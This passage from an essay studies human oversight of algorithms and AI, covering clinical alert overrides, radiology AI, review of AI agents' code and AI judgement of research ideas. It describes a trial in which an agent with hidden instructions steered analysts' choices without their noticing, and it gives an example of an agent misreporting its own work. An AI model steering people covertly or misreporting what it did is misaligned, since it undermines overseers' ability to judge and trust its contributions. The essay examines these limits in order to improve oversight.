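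Alerts about kidney function fit the private-information explanation well. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78% of these alerts, but reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides were for patients whose kidney function had dipped temporarily or was fluctuating, so the test result that triggered the alert was misleading.

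Other records show that doctors relied on a patient's history, but not whether they were right to do so. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that a patient's genes could make certain painkillers risky. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before, but about 4% for patients who had not. Earlier use is weak evidence of safety if the patient took the drug only briefly or at a lower dose.

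When most alerts are false, doctors can be right nearly all the time and still miss many of the alerts that matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul.

| | Alerts | Doctor rightly followed or overrode it | Doctor wrongly followed or overrode it | Unclear |
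|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the patient | 28 | 13 followed | 15 overrode | 0 |
| Not relevant | 354 | 340 overrode | 8 followed | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately to 353 of the alerts, or 92%. Ignoring every alert would have been appropriate for 354. The doctors were clearly better than chance at telling which alerts mattered, since they overrode 96% of the irrelevant ones and 54% of the relevant ones, but so few alerts were relevant that this ability barely changed the total. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because Park and colleagues chose types of alert that doctors often overrode. The alerts also did not require a response, so some doctors may never have read them.

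The evidence for alert fatigue, in which constant false alarms turn overriding into a habit, is weaker than its popularity as an explanation among researchers suggests. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and could not establish the cause.

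How often doctors override an alert also depends on how hard the software makes it to do so. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Part of this gap is presumably due to how serious the problems were. Still, an override rate is weak evidence about doctors' judgement unless one also knows how hard it was to override the alerts.

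### Radiologists and AI reading the same image

Risk scores and medication alerts are much simpler than current AI, but recent records from radiology cover deep-learning systems. If overrides help mainly when the reviewer has information the algorithm lacks, they should help little in radiology, because the reviewer and the AI mostly work from the same image.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which staff at five English hospital trusts could see an AI's findings as they reported on 93,326 chest X-rays. Their reports differed from the AI's findings on 30% of the X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 21,511 (81%). Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients.

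| AI's reading of the X-ray | Staff's reading | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

When the AI and the staff disagreed about a patient who had cancer, the AI called the X-ray abnormal more than twice as often as the staff did. Not all of the 53 cases in which only the AI did so were staff mistakes, since the AI may have flagged something unrelated to the cancer. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors. The experts' verdicts are not an independent check. Among the disagreements in which the experts found nothing to act on, 57 patients turned out to have lung cancer.

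*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,143 readings of X-rays for broken bones at a hospital where radiologists could choose whether to consult an AI. Their reports differed from the AI's on 144 readings. The published totals imply that the radiologists were right on 68 of these and the AI on 76, so accepting the AI's answer every time would have given eight more correct readings. The radiologists missed 57 fractures that the AI found, and the AI missed 37 that the radiologists found. Nobody recorded whether a radiologist had looked at the AI's answer, so some of these differences may not have been overrides.

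The evidence so far fits the prediction, but two experiments complicate it. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists read X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. When most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. They had no additional facts about the child that would explain this, so it was probably because they knew how such bones look and the AI had been trained on few of them.

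In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents but only 55% of those with consultants. Both groups read the same images, so the difference again came from what the readers knew.

The explanation therefore has to include knowledge of a type of case as well as facts about a particular one. This makes it more accurate but harder to test, because we could explain any successful override by saying the person must have known something. The evidence is most convincing where someone can name the information and show that the system lacked it, as with the hotline calls in Allegheny County or the temporary dips in kidney function. It is weaker for the bail judges, because researchers mostly had to infer what private information they had.

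Reviewers can also lose the advantage of having information that the algorithm lacks. If Allegheny County repaired the database queries and gave the tool a transcript of each call, the tool's scores would probably improve, but workers would lose much of what had let them correct it. They would then have to judge whether the tool had drawn the right conclusion from the same facts they were using. A reviewer faces the same task when an AI system presents an unfamiliar argument based on documents anyone can read.

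## What software repositories show about review of AI-written code

Programmers who review an AI agent's code usually have less private information than hotline workers or doctors do, because the agent can read the same files. They may still know things that nobody wrote down, such as what a customer really wanted.

Programmers, and now AI agents, propose changes to a shared program by opening a pull request, which lists the lines to add and remove and explains the purpose of the change. Other programmers can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections and approve the change. If the people who run the project accept it, they merge it into the main program. GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, has a public record of what everyone wrote, so researchers can study far more reviews than any experiment could include. But the record doesn't show what reviewers read or thought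 if they didn't comment on it.

### What reviewers find in human code

Code review turns up many defects that running the program cannot. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from nine reviews at companies and 23 by students, and found that 75% had no effect on how the program visibly behaved. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during review. These figures cover only the problems reviewers found, so they don't show how many functional bugs reviewers missed. But they suggest that it is a mistake to expect review mainly to stop bugs. *What happens in my code reviews?* also notes this mismatch between expectations and results in earlier research.

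To find a functional bug, a reviewer has to understand what the code is meant to do and which other parts of the program depend on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) classified the comments that opened conversations about particular lines of code. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of these comments were attempts to understand it. One reviewer, for example, asked why the author was removing a piece of test code. A human author can usually answer such a question from memory. An AI agent can answer too, but the reviewer can't easily tell whether it gives the real reason for the change.

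### How often people review agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. The last two columns of the table below compare pull requests by agents and by people in projects that had both.

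| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed by AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The 84% may overstate how much AI-written code goes unreviewed. Duma and colleagues warn that people may inspect a change without leaving a comment, and they had to count silent approvals as no review. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each. The low overall rate of human review therefore seems to reflect which projects use agents more than a tendency to neglect AI-written code.

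When people commented on agents' pull requests, about 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and other messages to automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These totals still include remarks such as "thanks". The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so people may have commented less because the agents' changes were simpler.

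*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests in 2,860 GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had received no human review. By February 2026 this share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. But the paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented less over time. These findings could both be true if more projects began to require a review while each reviewer became less careful.

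Who reviews the changes also matters. The next table gives each project's average over the whole period, so its figures for unreviewed changes are higher than those for February 2026.

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or the person who set the agent to work | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
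| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who prompted the agent counts as a reviewer, someone other than the author reviewed 65.5% of the agent-written changes, compared with 48% of the human-written ones. If that person counts as the author, the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. Someone who asks an agent for code and must decide whether to use it is reviewing AI output, and knows better than anyone what the code should do. But they may know no more than a stranger about how it works, and a colleague might notice things they would miss.

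### What people write about AI code

The study by Zhong and colleagues covers 278,790 conversations in 300 projects. A person opened a review of agent-written code in only 6,519 of them (2.3%). About half of people's opening comments suggested improvements, whoever had written the code. People tried to understand the code in 17% of comments on agents' work, compared with 31% on human work. Summed across the published categories, about 23% of comments on agents' code contained a question, compared with 43% on human code. Comments that told the author what to change without asking anything or pointing out a weakness made up 33% of those on agents' code, compared with 12% on human code.

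Reviewers may have asked less because agents had described their changes more fully or because the changes were simpler, in which case nothing was lost. But they may have thought it was pointless to ask an agent for its reasons. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they check difficult logic. For human-written changes, 71% said they asked the author for clarification, but only 50% said they asked the person who had prompted the AI. Reviewers who stop asking may approve code they understand less well.

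The types of defect that people reported also differed a little, with logic errors making up 9% of those in agents' code and 16% of those in human code. Agents may have made fewer logic errors, or reviewers may have missed more of them. The comments aren't enough to tell which, because nobody independently checked the code for remaining errors.

Conversations about agents' code were nearly 12% longer, but some of the extra discussion was not about whether the code was correct. In one conversation, the agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request, then said it could not create one when the reviewer asked where it was. The number of comments or rounds of discussion is therefore a poor measure of how carefully anyone checked the code.

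### Duplicated code

An agent may write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. The program works, but someone who later fixes a bug in one copy may not know about the other. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this in 617 pull requests from one Python project, crewAI. They used a model to convert each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes would have similar vectors even if the wording differed. Each pull request's redundancy score was the closest match between any function it added and any function already in the project:

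score = highest cos(new function, existing function)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, so agents scored nearly twice as high on this measure of duplicated logic. The difference appeared mostly at scores between 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may resemble each other without being interchangeable, so the higher average doesn't mean that agents wrote twice as many duplicates.

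Huang and colleagues also used emotion-detection software on reviewers' comments in a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Reviewers were no harsher about agents' code than about human code, and expressed less anger and disgust. The researchers conclude that reviewers overlook the duplication because the code looks plausible. The evidence for this is thin, because they did not check whether reviewers had noticed any of the duplicates, most of the comments came from other projects, and a reviewer can politely ask for a duplicate to be removed.

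Even so, duplication may well be an error that reviewers don't look for. A duplicate function can pass every test, and a pull request shows the new copy but not the old one, so the reviewer sees nothing wrong. To notice the duplication, reviewers must remember the existing function or suspect that there is one and search for it. Some do suspect it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 158 people described agents' pull requests as harder to approve, and 27% of them mentioned needless complexity, duplication or code that would be hard to maintain. One said that AI's duplication was hard to spot from the changed files alone. Researchers could test whether reviewers normally look for duplication by planting duplicates and telling only half of the reviewers to look for them, as in the earlier experiment with security flaws.

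### Bugs found before and after merging

Records of bugs come closer to showing what reviewers miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a test called CRBugBench from 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects. In about half of the cases, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the code's author fixed it before merging. In the rest, someone reported the bug only after the change was in use, and the researchers traced it to the pull request that introduced it. They gave each original pull request to AI reviewers without saying that it contained a bug.

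The best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. A bug counted as identified only if it was in one of the five comments that the AI ranked as most important. The AI found most of the bugs that people had missed before merging, using only what was in the repository at the time, so lack of access to the facts can't be why people missed those bugs. Reviewers may have lacked the knowledge to interpret the code or the time to read it, or nobody may have reviewed it.

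The AI did worse on the bugs that people had missed, which suggests that people and AI find some of the same bugs difficult. Having an AI check the same code is still useful, but it catches fewer of the remaining bugs than its 79.6% success rate on the bugs people caught would suggest. If people caught half of the bugs and the AI caught 64.2% of the rest, together they would find about 82%. This assumes that people act on every correct comment the AI makes and don't become less careful because the AI is also checking.

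The test also counts only bugs caught, not false alarms, so it can't show how well an AI reviewer tells good code from bad. Evidence from real projects suggests that false alarms are common. Zhong and colleagues found that programmers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. In a sample of rejected AI suggestions that someone had replied to, 29% were incorrect. Some of the others were sound, but the programmer had dealt with them in another way, so the low adoption rate exaggerates how often the AI was wrong. These figures also end in November 2025, and AI reviewers have improved quickly since. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Anthropic's leading model in February 2026 caught 48% of the bugs, and its leading model in July caught 72%.

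When AI reviewers missed a bug, they had usually looked in the right place but not recognised it. The leading models opened the file containing the bug in 96% of attempts but identified the bug in only 56%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and rarely ran the code. In one case, the author had stated what a faulty condition was supposed to do in both a code comment and the pull request description, and every model approved the condition because they all relied on that account instead of checking independently.

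The bugs come from pull requests from 2015 to 2026 that the researchers did not select for being AI-written, and coding agents may make different mistakes. The AI reviewers may also have learned about some of the public projects in training. On 800 tasks from a large company's private code, the reviewers did up to 25.5% worse, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines alone (23%, compared with 46% in the public projects).

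### What reviewers say they rely on

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, the same people answered questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Most said they were stricter with the AI-written ones.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
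| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Reviewers thus said they relied more on their own reasoning for AI-written code, but that reasoning is the check most likely to fail when the code uses a method they don't know. The share who ran or inspected tests to check difficult logic also rose, from 52% to 65%, although fewer would approve a change because of the tests alone. That caution makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, since it may have built the same mistaken assumption into the code and the tests. About 21% said they rewrote some of the AI's logic, up from 11%. Rewriting gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's, but it uses up some of the time the AI saved.

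Their trust in a change also depended on different things when AI had written it. For human-written changes, 73% considered how well the author knew that part of the program, while for AI-written changes, 44% considered how well the person who had prompted the AI knew it. More people considered the size of the change when AI had written it (58%, compared with 45% for human-written changes).

These answers describe what people think they do. Many of the people invited had commented on pull requests in public projects, so careful reviewers may have been more likely to take part. The GitHub records give less reason to think reviewers are strict, especially Agarwal and colleagues' finding that half of agents' pull requests received no review comments. Reviewers who say they block changes when uncertain may still approve many others because nothing made them uncertain.

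Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, with help from language models. They then worked out by hand how the writers thought AI was affecting review. A common complaint was that AI produces code faster than people can read it, so reviewers start to skim. Writers also said that polished code makes them less wary, and that reviewing is slow when they have to work out what the code was meant to do. Others said they had become suspicious of AI and now read every line. These opposing reactions may be why programmers describe such different experiences.

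These accounts suggest explanations for the records but don't test them. People with strong opinions write more posts, companies that sell review tools write some of them, and AI may have written others. If the writers are right about polish, AI could make a reviewer's usual warning signs less useful. Clumsy code from a person often comes with bugs, so a reviewer can treat it as a reason to look harder, but an agent can write tidy code even when the logic is wrong.

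### Large and unfamiliar changes

None of these studies measured how new a change was to its reviewer, and size is the easiest substitute. After adjusting for other differences between pull requests, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of an AI reviewer catching the bug fell by about 41% with an increase of one standard deviation in size (on a logarithmic scale). The odds of catching it were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for those that required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. The second result comes closer to measuring novelty, because it concerns what a reviewer has to know beyond the changed lines. But both results describe AI reviewers, and people may respond differently.

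In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of them incorrect. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but telling them that AI had written a revision made no clear difference. This is the best sign in the software research that people catch fewer errors when code is harder to check. Complexity isn't the same as novelty, though, since an expert may know a complex piece of code very well. Size is an imperfect stand-in for novelty too, because a change that renames one function in 500 files is easy to understand, while a single new line in an encryption routine may be too difficult for most reviewers.

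Projects may also spend less effort reviewing changes they think are safe. Among projects that merged some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that no human reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 41% of agents' reorganisations of existing code and 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human-written changes, the figure varied only between 8% and 14%. Skipping review of low-risk changes is sensible, but an unreviewed test can cause trouble if someone relies on it to approve other code.

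Researchers could measure familiarity more directly, because repositories record who has edited each file. They could compare how often bugs are later found in changes approved by people who had worked on those files with how often they are found in changes approved by people who had not. The comparison would need to allow for how projects choose reviewers, since a difficult change may go to the person who knows the code best. It would also miss bugs that nobody found. CRBugBench has the same gap, because its "missed" bugs are only those that eventually caused a problem someone reported. If the bugs that remain hidden are harder to detect, the AI reviewer would catch less than 64.2% of all the bugs that people miss.

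Studies disagree about whether projects accept AI agents' pull requests more or less often than people's. Agarwal and colleagues cite several that found lower acceptance rates for agents, and another that found higher rates for Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Much of this research uses the same collection of pull requests, but results vary with which agents and projects the researchers include. Even if the studies agreed, acceptance rates would reveal little about the quality of review. Suppose that 80 of 100 pull requests are sound and a project accepts 80. Careful reviewers might have accepted exactly the sound ones, but reviewers who chose 80 at random would have accepted about 16 faulty ones.

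## Judgement calls and research ideas with no answer key

A bug that slips through code review may still be discovered when the program fails. Many expert decisions have no such test. An economist may have good reasons for choosing either of two respectable statistical methods, and nothing that happens later will prove one of them right. Reviewers have to decide whether to back a new research idea before anyone knows if it is good.

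### An agent with a random preference

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) is a randomised trial of how much an AI agent influences choices of the first kind. Fifty people experienced in causal inference (working out what effect a programme or treatment has had) spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or close a subsidised advisory service, and its board required a productivity gain of about 3–4%.

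The analysts had to make four analytical decisions and then a recommendation. Turner (2026) lists the two options for each in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare levels and adjust for other differences |
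| Farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report, none of the analysts guessed that anyone had set the agent's preferences.

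In the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. They would have chosen it about half the time if the agent had no influence. Averaged over the two options, analysts picked an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points. The next table shows this effect and the three others that the researchers registered in advance as their main tests. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the agent's preference had no effect.

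| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice in the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommendation that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching after taking a side | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and could be due to chance, although a trial with 50 people can easily miss a moderate effect. But the agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, its four random preferences on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, explains that this happened because each analytical choice could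 move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to push it across the board's threshold. An analyst could therefore draw a careful conclusion from an estimate that the agent's random preferences had largely determined.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, and presumably about 7% of the time when it agreed. People in the datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues switched from a wrong answer to correct advice only 34% of the time. The analysts may have switched more readily because both options were defensible, or because the agent could answer their objections. The 60% is probably based on few cases, though. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, which leaves at most about 46 of the 200 analytical decisions in which the analyst spoke first.

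Research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were much better than novices at rejecting wrong suggestions, but each mammogram had a correct rating for them to find. When two statistical methods are both acceptable, knowing more about statistics does not show which one is right. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and a group of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience.

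When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so this doesn't mean they had forgotten what happened or were hiding anything. People asked why they chose a method usually give the reasons for it, and may not think to add who suggested it. But a manager who read these justifications could not have told how much the agent had contributed.

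Unlike an ordinary agent, the agent in this trial had instructions to take a side. KIberblick reports that without those instructions it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it has consistent preferences of its own. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. These limitations justify some caution about the borderline results, but hardly about an effect of 72 points.

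### Why this deference is not an error in the usual sense

All the evidence on review in earlier chapters depended on sorting cases by whether the AI and the reviewer were right, which is impossible here. If both options are defensible, an analyst can neither miss an error by following the agent nor reject a right answer by refusing its suggestion. Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly point out that the word "overreliance" assumes a decision has a correct answer. Analysts who took the agent's suggestion were arguably sensible, because they saved time on a choice between equally good options.

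The coin flip also lets us estimate how often the analyst would have chosen differently if the agent had argued for the other option. Assuming nobody picked an option merely to defy the agent, this is true of about 72% of the analytical decisions. In those cases, the analyst's knowledge of statistics and of the cooperative did not determine the choice. Herdağdelen and colleagues could not tell whether analysts were persuaded or simply went along. Being persuaded by a good argument is normally fine, but here the agent argued for only one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

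This matters most to people who rely on the analyst's signature. A board that hires two analysts expects each to use their own judgement, so that their agreement is evidence for the result. If both use the same agent, their agreement may reflect only that agent's tendencies. Bowkis and colleagues worried about a similar problem, in which ten AI-written papers share a false assumption, but here the shared assumption need not be false. Each analysis could be respectable while the whole profession drifted towards the methods one model tends to use.

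A reviewer who only looks for errors won't notice any of this, as KIberblick points out, because nothing in the analysis is wrong. But an agent could check how much the choices matter by running the analysis with every combination of them. Four decisions with two options each allow 16 combinations, which would probably run quickly. The board could ignore the choices if every combination gave a gain above 4%, but if some gave 1% and others 6%, it would need to know that the result depended on them. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how other choices would change the conclusions. Some choices also aren't the analyst's to make. The board had never said what it meant by productivity, and the analyst in a real cooperative could have asked.

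### Serious flaws with and without AI

The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that have right and wrong answers. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the coin flips. According to 新智元, 61 people took part and 11 chose to work without AI, so the percentages represent about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but the people who chose to work without AI may have differed in skill or motivation from those who used it.

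*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company sets for job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, which compared people with and without AI, because everyone in this study had it. Using an agent may reduce flaws on average, but delegating too much may bring some of them back.

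If the lower flaw rate is real, a company that judged the agent by counting flaws would see only an improvement. It would have no reason to ask who chose the measure of productivity, even though that choice could decide the recommendation.

### How experts judge new ideas

People still make most of the decisions about which research to pursue. *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI agents' judgement about experiments, cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas. If agents propose more ideas, people will more often have to choose among proposals they would not have thought of.

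In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise. Foss (2014), in *Evaluating New Ideas*, contrasts the second finding with the folklore that academics favour their own field.

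These results involve two kinds of novelty. Evaluators were more generous to proposals far from their own field, which were novel in the sense used so far because they differed from what the evaluators knew. The evaluators probably saw fewer of the faults in these proposals. The proposals they marked down for novelty were new compared with the existing literature, so nobody had much experience with which to defend them. A reviewer may therefore be lenient towards an AI system that borrows an unfamiliar method that is standard in another field, but harsh towards one that proposes something unprecedented.

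The random assignment shows that the match between evaluator and proposal affected the score, but it doesn't show which scores were fair. Specialists may have been harsher because they recognised real problems. Highly novel projects may also fail more often, which would make lower scores reasonable. To count wrongful rejections, somebody would have to fund the rejected proposals too.

Experts don't agree closely enough to serve as an answer key. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-written research ideas on six qualities, without knowing which system produced them. The average correlation between experts was 0.57, so one expert's scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in another's. They agreed least on soundness, the quality closest to whether an idea is wrong. The same person's ratings can also change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts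 over time in AI ideation*, found that 57 researchers' ratings of the same ideas rose over time by 0.61 points on a 10-point scale.

Finished papers are not much easier to judge. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees independently review about 10% of submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected three quarters of the other's choices, so the committees shared some judgement, but not much.

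Asking an AI to judge the ideas does not clearly help. In *InsightPro*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another (0.59), except on soundness. The model could add another opinion, but its judgements can't be treated as correct answers, which the experts couldn't provide either.

### Ideas rated before and after someone carried them out

The best way to find out whether reviewers judged an idea well is to carry it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen idea, written either by an expert or by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

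Experts rated the AI's ideas above the human ideas at the proposal stage. Once the ideas had been tested, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. Reviewers had evidently given the AI's ideas credit for merits that the experiments didn't bear out. The final scores were still opinions, but reviewers now had measurements to base them on.

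The language model in that study is now old, but *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, still concludes that AI-generated ideas often get worse once someone implements them. The survey also warns that research code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. Implementing an idea is therefore an imperfect test, because a bug may make a good idea fail or a bad one appear to work.

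*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that some rejected AI ideas deserve rejection. It tests whether AI agents can anticipate which problems and methods a research community will pursue. Some AI proposals matched nothing the community went on to do. Experts who did not know the source judged these proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that were equally unlike the rest, which suggests that they were not simply good ideas that people had overlooked. The comparison somewhat favours the human side, because the human ideas had already made it into papers and many failed ideas never do. The experts may also share the community's prejudices.

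### An X-ray experiment run with agents

Once an experiment is under way, a scientist has to review a long series of smaller decisions. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records one collaboration between a scientist and AI agents in full. Over three sessions and more than 50 active hours, the scientist directed a team of agents built on Claude Code at a synchrotron, an accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. The team studied films of nanoparticles that pack together in different patterns. One agent ran the instrument, another analysed the measurements, and a third set up the statistical model that chose where to measure next. The scientist set the goal and changed it along the way, for example from finding the spot with the strongest signal to tracing the boundary of a region.

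The agents left the numerical work to established software for controlling the instrument, analysing the X-ray patterns and choosing the next measurement, so the scientist could rely on these methods without checking each calculation. Judgement was still needed, mostly to decide which signal to follow and how to interpret it. Between 61% and 67% of the messages involved interpretation or judgement. The share of contributions about methods or science, rather than operating the equipment, rose from 46% in the first session to between 56% and 61% in the later ones.

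Luthra and colleagues used AI models to trace through the transcripts who had made, caught and fixed each mistake. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved several participants, and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input. These figures suggest the team members did check one another's work, but "participant" includes the agents, so a correction could have involved two agents and not the scientist.

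The corrections also can't establish anyone's detection rate. Nobody planted errors, so the transcripts show only the mistakes somebody noticed. If the team caught 30 errors, the record would look the same whether it had missed none or 300. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would need to know the true state of the sample or repeat the measurements independently.

A full record makes later review easier. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues on AI systems that carry out research and write it up. Failures were often hard to detect from the finished manuscript, but auditors found them much more effectively with the code and the complete log. For example, the log may show that the agent tried several other analyses before the one that worked, which is the only one the manuscript presents.

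### Faults that peer reviewers did not raise

AI can also review human research, which leaves people to judge whether its criticisms are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their subfields, all from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the official peer reviewers and from three AI agents that had read the same early version of each paper. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether it had enough evidence.

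The best AI reviewer, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The comparison slightly favors the AI because the researchers allowed it at most five criticisms per paper, whereas the human reviews averaged almost nine and probably included more minor points.

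About 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised did not appear in any human review. Some were probably faults that the human reviewers hadn't looked for, since an agent will read through a paper's code when a busy scientist may not. Others may have been problems that a human reviewer noticed but decided weren't worth mentioning, and some may not have been problems at all.

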